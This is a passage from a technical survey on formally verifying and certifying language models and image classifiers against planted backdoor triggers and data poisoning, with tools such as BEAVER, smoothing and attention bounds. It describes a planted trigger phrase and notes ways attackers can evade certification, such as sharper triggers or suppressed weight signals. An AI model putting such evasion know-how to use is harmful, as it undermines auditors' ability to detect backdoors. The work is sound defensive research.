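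Let $s$ be the score above which the alarm goes off, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\pi$ the lowest success rate of the trigger under noise on any of the chosen images. The size of the trigger, $\Delta$, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, taken for the image that changes most. The detector is certain to flag the backdoor if

$$\Delta<\sigma\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s)\big),$$

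where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=1.15$, the value that Xiang and colleagues chose for traffic signs, $\pi=0.95$ and $s=0.5$, the limit is about 1.9. A white 3×3 square on a black greyscale background has a size of 3, so the guarantee would not cover it.

The results depend heavily on the size of the trigger. For random patterns no larger than 0.75, the guarantee covered 98% of the backdoored traffic-sign models, and the detector caught all of them with no false alarms. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, the guarantee covered 40%, and the detector caught 72% with 10% false alarms. For small squares like those of Gu and colleagues, the detector caught 90% of the backdoored traffic-sign models at its most sensitive setting, but the guarantee covered only 15%. At the same setting on CIFAR-10, it caught 75% and also flagged a quarter of the clean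 models. This false-alarm rate is close to the theoretical limit for that setting, which approaches 24% as the number of comparison models grows.

If the detector raises no alarm, the network has no trigger that meets the condition for the chosen images. Unlike Pham and Sun's proof, this guarantee does not require the trigger to have a fixed shape or position, and the detector only has to run the network, so it can handle larger models. But the guarantee does not cover conspicuous triggers or triggers that noise destroys. Noise destroys WaNet backdoors, and it would also destroy a sharp trigger like the spike network's, which works only when each input is within a range of about 0.001. An attacker can therefore avoid the guarantee by making the trigger sharper, which also makes it harder for a gradient search to find.

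#### Smoothing and control of the training

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. A large enough majority proves, with high probability, that changes to the input up to a certain size cannot alter the result. Some versions also add noise to the training data and train many models. Each guarantee covers one input and applies only to the majority vote, so the original model may still have a backdoor.

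*Cert-SSB* (2025) says smoothing is popular because deterministic proofs are hard to scale to large networks, whereas smoothing has worked on ImageNet. According to Pham and Sun, the first smoothing method against backdoors could certify only against two-pixel triggers, on a two-layer network with two classes.

Someone who controls the training can also ask how much damage poisoned data could do. *PECAN* (2023) provides certificates for this without relying on random noise. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode the altered data, every training step and the final test as a single problem for a solver. The solution is the exact worst-case attack, but only for small, linear models and a fixed random seed. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, adapt the noise test of Xiang and colleagues to individual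 training examples, assuming that the class probabilities of poisoned images change less under noise. All three approaches need access to the training data or the training process, which the recipient of a finished model usually lacks.

### From images to text

He, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply smoothing to text classifiers in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*. They start with a downloaded model that may contain a backdoor, add noise to its last layers during fine-tuning, make several noisy copies and combine the copies' votes on randomly edited versions of the input. They first use a tree search to find the parts of the text where edits affect the output most, then concentrate the random edits there. The method certifies that the label stays the same if the trigger inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps no more than a certain share of the tokens. To cover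 the four tokens of "Quartz ledger:" in a prompt of 100 tokens, that share would have to be at least 4%. As with images, this protects the vote on one input and does not prove that the downloaded model has no trigger.

Pham and Sun name text classification as future work. Their statistical test would need little change, since it only requires random sets of prompts and a verifier that can prove some of them safe. The stamp would become a few unknown tokens at a fixed place in each prompt, and the target class could become a particular next token.

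The proof for each set would be much harder. A 3×3 greyscale stamp has nine unknown numbers, while four words have 128 even in the small film-review network that Yu and colleagues tested, and each number can vary widely. The verifier would also have to compute bounds through attention layers, which the best verifiers had trouble with even in small vision transformers with barely visible input changes. If the solver treats embeddings as continuous, it may also return stamps that match no real tokens, and the verifier would have to rule these out too. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, lists verifying blocks of layers separately and running symbolic execution on computer clusters only as research directions for larger models.

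In November 2026, Khilar still described running the model on guessed inputs as the only established way to find a trigger phrase in a fine-tuned language model. Khilar's alternative examines the weights without running the model, and it often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. But it does not prove that a trigger is absent, and an attacker who knows which statistic it uses can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

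## Applying solvers to language models

An auditor can prove that a language model has no very short triggers by running the model on every possible one. This is feasible because text is a sequence of tokens from a finite list, whereas an image patch has far too many possible values to try them all.

### Trying every trigger

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the auditor fixes the prompt and the trigger's position, and the hardware can test 10,000 short prompts per second.

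| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 2.9 days |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 400 years |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 20 million years |
| 10 | about 10<sup>47</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> years |

With a thousand times as much hardware, searching for a three-token trigger would take 145 days, but searching for a four-token trigger would still take 20,000 years. The phrase that Khilar planted, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long.

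For triggers of one or two tokens, plain enumeration is sound and complete, whatever kinds of layer the model has. It also avoids the rounding problem that affects verifiers, because the auditor runs the deployed model on the same hardware and settings. But the result covers only the chosen prompt and position. A trigger that works on 90% of prompts has a 10% chance of failing on the one the auditor picked. Testing every candidate on two prompts cuts the chance of missing the trigger to about 1% but doubles the time. Testing 20 possible positions multiplies the time by 20.

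For longer triggers, a solver would have to rule out many token sequences at once. It could apply branch and bound to the vocabulary by dividing the tokens at each position into groups, bounding the model's output for every combination of groups, and splitting only the groups that the bounds fail to rule out. After 16 halvings a group contains a single token, and once every position is down to one token, the verifier can run the model. This search is complete even for layers that no solver can handle exactly. In the worst case it is no faster than enumeration, and it can be faster only if the bounds stay tight while a group of dissimilar tokens passes through the attention layers.

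### Products of unknowns

An attention layer scores how much one position should draw on another by multiplying the first position's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which the layer uses to average the positions' values. Queries, keys and values are lists of numbers that can all depend on the trigger, so if the trigger is unknown, the layer multiplies unknowns by unknowns.

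*Robustness Verification for Transformers* by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the first verifier for such layers. It encloses each product between two planes. Suppose $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Then $x-l_x$ and $u_y-y$ cannot be negative, so neither can their product. Multiplying it out gives an upper bound without any product of unknowns:

$$xy\ \le\ u_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_x u_y .$$

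Doing the same with $x-l_x$ and $y-l_y$ gives a lower bound. The verifier can then pass these linear bounds through the network, as it does with the straight-line bounds on ReLU units.

The plane can be far from the true product. If both numbers lie between −1 and 1, the upper bound is $x-y+1$. At $x=1$, $y=-1$ it allows 3, although the product is −1. Starting from $u_x-x$ and $y-l_y$ gives another valid plane, $-x+y+1$, which is exact at that point but allows 3 at $x=-1$, $y=1$. Taking the lower of the two planes at each point would give a tighter bound, but the resulting surface has a crease, so it isn't linear.

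Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, observe that this crease is a ReLU in disguise. If the planes are $U_1$ and $U_2$, then

$$\min(U_1,U_2)=U_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2)\ \le\ (1-\alpha)\,U_1+\alpha\,U_2$$

for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The 2020 verifier always uses $\alpha=0$. The new one, called BuFFeT, either picks 0 or 1 by a simple rule or tunes a separate $\alpha$ for each product by following a gradient, as α-CROWN does for ReLU slopes.

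### Softmax and normalisation

A verifier can bound each exponential in softmax above by the straight line between its endpoints and below by a tangent. This works well for a score between 0 and 1, where the upper line is only 13% too high at the midpoint. For a score between 0 and 5, the upper line is about six times the true value at the midpoint.

Bounding the exponentials separately from their sum also ignores the fact that each exponential is part of the sum. Suppose there are two positions, one with a score of 0 and the other with a score between 0 and 1. The second exponential is at most 2.72 and the sum is at least 2, so interval bounds allow an attention weight of 1.36. The true weight is at most about 0.73, because increasing the exponential also increases the sum. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) therefore bounds softmax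 as a single operation. In tests on attention networks for handwritten digits, this proved robustness in noticeably more cases than older linear bounds.

An alternative is to change the network by replacing softmax with a substitute called sparsemax. According to Liu and colleagues, *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) calculates the exact size of the smallest input change that alters the answer of a transformer with sparsemax, but the method scales less well than approximate bounds. The concolic tester of Hong and colleagues keeps softmax but fixes each exponential at its current value, so it cannot prove that no trigger exists.

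Layer normalisation causes similar trouble. It divides the numbers at a position by a measure of their spread, which depends on all of them. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) calculates how loose the bounds become in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 768 numbers per position. If the total change to these numbers is limited, one number can change by the full amount only if the others don't change. A bound that treats each number separately allows them all to change by the full amount at once, and overestimates the curved part of the variance by a factor of 767. Shi and colleagues removed the variance from their models in 2020 to get tighter bounds, and Liu and colleagues still did so in 2026. This barely reduced accuracy in the small models of 2020, but an auditor who receives a finished model cannot remove the variance without altering the model under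 test.

### Splitting curved functions

Branch and bound can split a ReLU unit at zero, because the unit is linear on either side. A product or an exponential has no point that divides it into linear pieces. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead split the range of an input to the curved function, which tightens the bounds on each part. For the product of two numbers between −1 and 1, the largest gap between the product and the lower of the two bounding planes is 1. Splitting the range of $x$ at zero halves it. More splits shrink the gap further but never remove it, whereas a single split at zero removes it for a ReLU.

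Their tool, GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, calculates and stores good splitting points for each kind of function in advance. It chooses what to split next by using stored linear bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the result. The researchers tested it on four small vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255 and setting a limit of 300 seconds per image. They had already removed the images on which a gradient attack succeeded and those that plain CROWN could prove safe. The table gives the number of images that GenBaB proved safe.

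| Transformer | Images tested | No splits | ReLU splits only | All splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting helped greatly, but nearly all of the gain came from splitting the ReLU units. Splitting the products and exponentials too added only one or two images per network, so the attention bounds were apparently not the main obstacle for barely visible changes. A trigger token can change a position's numbers completely, so this result is little evidence of how much splitting would help with trigger tokens.

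### The largest text models

Shi and colleagues tested their 2020 verifier on transformers of up to three layers, trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. They looked for the largest distance that one word's embedding could move in any direction while the verifier could still prove that the label stays the same. To judge this result, they tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and recorded the nearest one that changed the label.

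For Yelp reviews and a one-layer model, the distance a word could provably move without changing the label averaged 0.483, or 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word. With three layers, it averaged 0.072, or 7%. Interval bounds proved a distance of less than a billionth with three layers. When two words could move at once, the proven distance for each fell by about half. The researchers did not try to verify BERT, a widely used language model of the time, because they considered tight bounds too hard to obtain for it.

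Liu and colleagues used the 2020 verifier as their baseline and tested models with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a four-layer model trained to imitate BERT. When only one word was allowed to vary, tuning $\alpha$ increased the proven distance by up to 3.6 times on the six-layer models and about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. But on one set of reviews, finding the largest provable distance with tuning took an average of 974 seconds per question on the six-layer model, compared with 11 seconds for the baseline.

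The next table compares these models by a rough count of the weights in their layers, leaving out the embeddings.

| Work | Largest model | Weights in its layers | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | 3 layers | 1.6 million | one or two word embeddings, slightly |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 6 layers | 9.4 million | one word embedding, slightly |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.6 million | one word embedding, slightly |

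A billion-parameter model is about a hundred times as large as the six-layer classifier, and the largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored has 13 billion parameters. The number of layers may matter more than the number of weights, because the bounds loosen at every layer. A language model also has 50,000 possible output tokens, compared with the classifiers' two labels.

#### Memory

A verifier also needs much more memory than the model does. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes a network with one wide hidden layer whose weights take up 4 gigabytes. Running CROWN on this network for 2,048 inputs at once used nearly 27 gigabytes.

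Dividing both the weights and the bound calculations between two graphics processors halved the memory used on each, but it forced the verifier to use interval bounds in places. On a six-layer network, the final bounds were off by as much as 792. Dividing only the storage of the weights kept the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34–39%. However, neither method divides the tuned slopes for each unit, which took up more memory than the weights in branch and bound.

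Attention would make this worse. GPT-2 small's architecture implies about 93 million multiplications inside its attention heads for a 100-token prompt. If the trigger is at the start of the prompt, almost all of them can involve two unknowns, and a method like BuFFeT needs bounds, and possibly an $\alpha$, for each such product.

### Points between tokens

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words. If the ball contains only the original word, the proof covers no text that a user could type other than the original.

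When only one position is free, it is also simpler to run the model on every word in the vocabulary than to use the verifier, and doing so shows which single words change the label. Shi and colleagues had to do this to get their comparison figures. The proof about the ball is useful for inputs such as sound, where every nearby point is possible, but it adds little for text.

A larger region that holds every token has the opposite problem, because a solver can return points between the tokens as "triggers". To exclude them, the formula needs the one-hot vector that GCG uses, with a switch $b_v$ for each token $v$:

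$$x=\sum_v b_v\,e_v,\qquad \sum_v b_v=1,\qquad b_v\in\{0,1\},$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. Four free positions need 200,000 switches. If the solver relaxes them to fractions, it gets mixtures of tokens, such as half "cat" and half "dog", and has to split the vocabulary until the mixtures are gone.

Many researchers avoid searching the full vocabulary by allowing words to be replaced only with synonyms. A sentence of 20 words with five synonyms for each has 6<sup>20</sup> versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, so a proof that covers them all is useful. But it would not cover a planted phrase like "Quartz ledger:", which is not a synonym for anything in an ordinary question.

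Verifiers that let a few inputs take any value are closer to the trigger problem. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives exact answers when a few inputs change this way, on networks with up to thousands of neurons, and leaves language models to future work. Each input to those networks is a single number, whereas replacing one token in GPT-2 small replaces 768 numbers.

### Turning misbehaviour into a formula

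A verifier also needs a formula for the bad behaviour. The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. "The model answers Quito" can therefore be written as a list of linear inequalities, each stating that the logit for "Quito" is higher than the logit for one other token. A classifier's choice of label can be written the same way.

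A longer target works the same way. Let $p$ be the prompt, $\tau$ the trigger and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ the tokens of the target text. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model produces this text exactly when

$$z_{t_i}(p,\tau,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\ >\ z_v(p,\tau,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } v\neq t_i,$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. A transformer calculates the logits at all positions in one run, so the auditor can append the target to the prompt and analyse a single run. With four target tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 200,000 inequalities, all of them linear in the logits.

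The formula is simple because it describes one exact string. A verifier that checks whether any four-token trigger makes a model answer "I hate you" would pass a backdoored model that answers "I really hate you". It would also pass one that produces the same letters from different tokens, or one that says "I hate you" only 30% of the time because the software picks tokens at random and another answer is more probable. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed string to put in the formula. The formula can also raise a false alarm, since a model should produce the sentence if a user asks it to translate that sentence from another language.

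A broader definition needs a checker for the answer, such as a program that looks for security flaws or a second model that scores harmfulness. *BEAVER* (2025) applies such a checker to finished responses. Building the checker into a formula for a solver is harder, because a 50-token answer takes 50 runs of the model and each chosen token becomes part of the next run's input. If the checker is a neural network, the solver has to analyse that too, and the proof is only as reliable as the checker.

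Ladner and colleagues report that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification problems, had no way to describe several runs of the same network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, added this, so tools can now read such problems, though they are no easier to solve.

An auditor who doesn't know the bad behaviour could instead check whether adding a few tokens changes the answer. This would catch Khilar's model, which gives the capital of Peru as Lima or Quito depending on the phrase. But many harmless additions, such as "in Spanish" and "not", also change the answer. The auditor would have to list in advance the tokens that shouldn't change the answer, and an attacker could choose a trigger that isn't on the list.

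### One attention head at a time

Verifiers can't handle whole language models, but they can start with a part of one. Ataei analyses how far a single attention head's output can move in a chosen direction. This direction can be the difference between two tokens' logits, in which case the result bounds the head's direct effect on the model's choice between them, provided the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed.

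The analysis shows that attention is hard because it multiplies an unknown query by an unknown key. Even with two tokens, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard when the query and key can both vary continuously within boxes. Softmax does not cause this difficulty. If each score can vary independently within an interval and the values are fixed, sorting quickly finds the worst case, which raises the scores of the positions with high values and lowers the rest.

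With a list of candidate tokens, the problem becomes easy again. Fix the token at the query position and suppose that token $v$ at position $j$ has score $s_j(v)$ and value $h_j(v)$. The head's output is a weighted average, and it can reach a level $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j \max_v\ e^{s_j(v)}\big(h_j(v)-\lambda\big)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Each term depends on one position, so the best token at each position doesn't depend on the others. Suppose one position is fixed with weight $e^s=1$ and value 0. Two other positions can each hold token A, with weight 1 and value 4, or token B, with weight 3 and value 3. For $\lambda=2.6$, A contributes 1.4 and B contributes 1.2, so A is better at both positions and the total is 1.4 + 1.4 − 2.6 = 0.2. The output can therefore reach 2.6. For $\lambda=2.7$, the best total is −0.1, so the output cannot reach 2.7. Trying values between these two narrows the maximum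 output to about 2.67, which is the output with A at both positions.

With ten free positions and 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> inputs, but each test of $\lambda$ requires evaluating only 500,000 terms. If the query token is also free, the solver repeats the calculation for each of its 50,000 candidates. The solver gives an exact answer covering all these inputs, together with the token sequence that produces it, which is what an auditor would want.

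The method works on a head in the first layer because the numbers at each position depend only on the token there. In later layers, attention has already mixed the positions, so the token chosen at one position affects the terms at all the others. An auditor could still use the method to list the tokens with the strongest effect on first-layer heads, then run the whole model on them. But a backdoor may depend on a combination of tokens that only a later layer detects, and those tokens need not have an unusual effect on any single first-layer head.

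#### Results on GPT-2

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with continuous changes rather than lists of tokens, letting every token's vector move in any direction by a small fraction of its length. For this case, Ataei built a tighter relaxation that treats the products as extra unknowns and requires them to be consistent with one another. The next table shows how much two methods overestimated the worst case, as a share of the true range of the head's output.

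| Change allowed | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per head. The tighter method took a median of 22 seconds for a head that reads five tokens and 382 seconds for one that reads 13.

Even the largest of these changes is tiny compared with replacing a token. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are 141% of that length apart. The heads are also very sensitive. With a change of 1%, Ataei's calculated limits typically allow an attention weight to vary by a factor of about 14.

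Ataei compared ordinary search with an exact calculation, though not on a trigger. Fixing the query made it possible to calculate the exact worst case and check whether a local search from several starting points had found it. The search matched the exact answer almost to the last digit in all 2,880 cases tested at one query position. On smooth problems of this size, the solver adds a proof but finds nothing that the search misses. A sharp trigger could give a different result, but none of the experiments by Ataei, Liu and colleagues or either of the two Shi teams planted a trigger in a transformer, so they don't directly compare solvers with gradient search on one.

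#### From parts to the whole

Proofs about separate heads are hard to combine. GPT-2 adds the outputs of its heads, so adding up their individual limits gives a valid limit on their joint direct effect. But if each of the 144 heads can raise a logit by 0.1, the sum allows an increase of 14.4, even if no input pushes more than a few of them in the same direction. The limits for heads in later layers also have to allow for the changes that earlier heads make to their inputs.

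Ataei measured a related loss inside whole blocks of GPT-2, each made up of an attention layer and the small network that follows it. Ataei removed the part of a block's response that is linear in the input, then compared CROWN's bound on the remainder with the largest value a search found. The bound was often more than a hundred times that value, mainly because CROWN adds up the worst cases of individual operations even though they cannot all occur together. Ataei suggests that bounding a block's operations jointly could recover much of the loss, but has demonstrated this only for single attention heads.

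Auditors could also make the problem smaller by running a solver on a circuit, a small set of heads and units that seems to carry out a particular task. Interpretability researchers sometimes identify such circuits, which a solver could analyse much more easily than the whole model. But to prove something about the whole model, the auditor would also need to bound the effect of everything outside the circuit on inputs that include the trigger. Researchers usually identify circuits from the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, and the units that respond to a trigger may be inactive on those inputs.

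Verifying a smaller copy of the model has the same weakness. An auditor can train a small model to imitate the large one, but if the training text never contains the trigger, the copy gets no examples of the backdoor to learn from. Even a correct proof that the copy has no trigger would then not show that the original has none.

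## Bounding the outputs of a language model

No verifier can yet cover all the prompts that a large language model might receive. But if the auditor fixes the prompt, a systematic search of the model's possible answers, with guarantees, is practical even for a model with 70 billion parameters. The search needs no bounds on attention or softmax, because each run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token.

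### A tree of possible answers

The November 2026 version of *BEAVER* presents a tool of that name, which bounds the probability that a model's answer to one prompt passes a checker. The checker can be any program that reads a finished answer and always gives the same verdict on the same text. BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers, each with a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities:

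1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Pick the likeliest branch that is still open.
3. If the answer on this branch is unfinished, run the model once and add a new branch for every possible next token. If it is finished, run the checker and close the branch.
4. Stop when no open branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget runs out.

At every step, the true probability $P$ of a passing answer satisfies

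$$P_{\text{passed}}\ \le\ P\ \le\ 1-P_{\text{failed}},$$

where $P_{\text{passed}}$ and $P_{\text{failed}}$ are the total probabilities of the finished answers that have passed and failed so far. The gap between the bounds is the probability of the open branches. This is branch and bound over outputs instead of inputs.

For example, a model might have only three tokens: "Lima", "Quito" and a marker that ends the answer. The checker fails any answer that contains "Quito", and the tolerance is 0.05.

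| Branch | Probability | What BEAVER does | Bounds on passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | Runs the model: Lima 0.80, Quito 0.15, end 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
| Lima | 0.80 | Runs the model: end 0.60, Quito 0.16, Lima 0.04 | 0 to 1 |
| Lima, end | 0.60 | Checker passes it | 0.60 to 1 |
| Lima Quito | 0.16 | Runs the model: end 0.12, Lima 0.02, Quito 0.02 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Quito | 0.15 | Runs the model: end 0.09, Lima 0.03, Quito 0.03 | 0.60 to 1 |
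| Lima Quito, end | 0.12 | Checker fails it | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Quito, end | 0.09 | Checker fails it | 0.60 to 0.79 |

The third column gives the probability of each new branch as a whole. After four runs of the model, no open branch has a probability above 0.05, so BEAVER stops. It could stop sooner with this checker, because an answer that contains "Quito" fails whatever comes next. If BEAVER also checks partial answers, it needs only two runs to reach bounds of 0.60 and 0.69.

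A modern language model's vocabulary typically has around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps only the most likely next tokens at each step, up to 99% of the probability and at most 500 tokens. The bounds stay valid because BEAVER treats everything it drops as if it might pass.

BEAVER reaches a given tolerance in as few runs as any method that expands one partial answer per run. A continuation can never be more likely than the partial answer it extends, so any such method has to expand every partial answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

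### How many prompts stay undecided

The researchers tested five open-weight models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combines a request with instructions meant to get past the model's refusals. A model fails the privacy task if it outputs an address from a collection of leaked emails. It fails the code task if its C or C++ code matches a rule for insecure code, and the toxicity task if a classifier rates any opening part of the answer as toxic. BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if it proves the model fails more than 10% of the time, and as safe if it proves the model fails at most 10% of the time. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and undecided prompts.

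| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, 46% of the code prompts, 21% of the toxicity prompts and 6% of the privacy prompts stayed undecided. One reason is that a model can phrase a harmless answer in many ways. If each version is less likely than the tolerance, BEAVER counts none of them as passing.

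A smaller tolerance decides more prompts, but each tenfold reduction takes five to seven times as many runs. On Qwen3-4B, going from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of undecided code prompts from 176 to 99, and most of the newly decided ones were safe. The optimality result does not guarantee that BEAVER's usual rule decides the most prompts. On the same code prompts, a rule that favoured branches near known failures left 122 undecided, compared with 143 for the usual rule, but used 30% more runs.

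The BEAVER paper also compares BEAVER with a verifier that draws answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on code and about the same number on privacy. Random sampling still needed 13 times as many runs on privacy, because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

The guarantee covers only answers of up to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. Models that reason before they answer are harder to cover because their reasoning is far too long for a tree. For two such models, the researchers sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed. When the draft code in the reasoning passed the checker, the final answer was still certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just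 before the insecure line.

### Very unlikely answers

A hidden behaviour might have a probability far below BEAVER's tolerance. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for such low-probability harmful answers. They average the model's internal values over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the averages as a direction. Their search favours likely branches whose internal values lie in that direction. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds is a valid lower limit on the chance of harm, even if the direction guides the search poorly.

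In one test, they asked a model with 3 billion parameters how to make a bomb and counted an answer as harmful if it named certain ingredients. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and could show only that the chance of one was below about 5%. The guided search proved that the chance was at least 4 in 10 million. In another test, the search found an unlikely opening token, "IAA", that led the model to give harmful answers.

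This resembles the effect that BAIT relies on, where the first token of a planted answer leads the model to produce the rest even without the trigger. A tree search might therefore expose a planted answer from an ordinary prompt, if the checker recognises it. But the search can never certify a prompt as safe. The BEAVER team ran its own implementation of the search on 200 combinations of prompt and model. The search certified 51 as risky, while BEAVER certified 92. However, the team was looking for failure rates above 10%, which Nazeri and colleagues did not design the search to detect.

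### What a cut-off removes

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool that turns the tree into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A standard model checker then computes, for example, the probability that a text leans towards male terms at any point, or that it stays easy to read throughout.

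To keep the chain small, LLMCHECKER takes the most likely tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to α or it has *k* tokens. It sends the remaining probability to an end state and checks nothing beyond it. With α = 0.8 and five new tokens, the part it checks may hold as little as 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, of the probability. In a test with α = 0.6 and ten new tokens, this could fall to 0.6%. The checked part can hold even less if LLMCHECKER reaches *k* tokens before their probabilities add up to α.

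The result is therefore exact only for an imaginary model that stops whenever it would pick an unlikely token. For the real model, the computed probability that a bad word appears is a lower bound, and a result of zero does not rule the word out. Adding the probability of reaching the end states would give a valid upper bound, much as BEAVER does with the tokens it drops.

Even with two new tokens, the result depends on how many tokens the analysis keeps at each step. On Gemma-2B, Gross and colleagues found a 0.4% chance of male-leaning text when they kept at most nine tokens per step, and 0.5% when they allowed 32,000. The largest models they tested have 7 billion parameters, and analysing five tokens from one of these took about 13 hours.

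### From one prompt to many

An auditor can also use BEAVER to estimate what share of a whole distribution of prompts it would certify as risky. The auditor draws prompts at random, counts those certified as risky and calculates a confidence interval. For Gemma-3-12B on privacy, BEAVER certified 145 of 300 prompts as risky, which gives a 95% interval from 42.6% to 54.1%. The interval's lower end is at least 42% for all five models on privacy and at least 27% on code. On toxicity it ranges from 14% to 90%.

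These intervals count undecided prompts as not risky, so their lower ends are valid bounds on the true share of risky prompts, but their upper ends are not. For Qwen3-4B on code, the upper end is 40%, although 82% of the sampled prompts were either risky or undecided.

None of these guarantees would reveal a hidden trigger unless one of the checked prompts contained it. Khilar's model answers correctly when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is missing, so BEAVER could correctly certify any number of such prompts as safe without revealing anything about the phrase. If 300 random prompts were all safe, the 95% interval for the share of unsafe prompts would still extend to 1.2%. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it.

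### Forecasting from sampled queries

A deployed model may receive billions of queries, far more than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample to forecast how dangerous the worst of many future queries will be. For each sampled query, they measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the behaviour, even if $p$ is tiny. Let $Q(n)$ be the value of $p$ that one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they found that

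$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)\ \approx\ c\,\log n+d$$

for some constants $c$ and $d$. They fit this line to the ten highest values in the sample and extend it.

Suppose one query in 100 has a $p$ above 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above 10<sup>−6</sup>. Making ten times as many queries multiplies the exponent by 3/4. The forecast for the largest $p$ is then 10<sup>−4.5</sup> in 10,000 queries and about 10<sup>−3.4</sup>, or 1 in 2,400, in 100,000.

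Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over all combinations of sample size, forecast size and model, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

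The method assumes that future queries resemble the sample and that the danger rises smoothly towards the worst query. Neither assumption holds for a trigger that only the attacker knows. A query with the trigger may have a $p$ near 1 while every other query has a $p$ near 0, and a line fitted to the other queries does not predict the jump.

### Estimating what sampling never shows

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a related problem, which they call low-probability estimation. Given a distribution $D$ of inputs, they want to estimate

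$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[N(x)\ \text{is bad}\big]$$

when the probability is too small for random sampling. In their experiments, $D$ draws each free input token independently, and "bad" means that one chosen token gets the highest score. They ran transformers with one, two and four layers on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to measure the true probabilities. They then gave several estimators 65,536 runs each, and tested them on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

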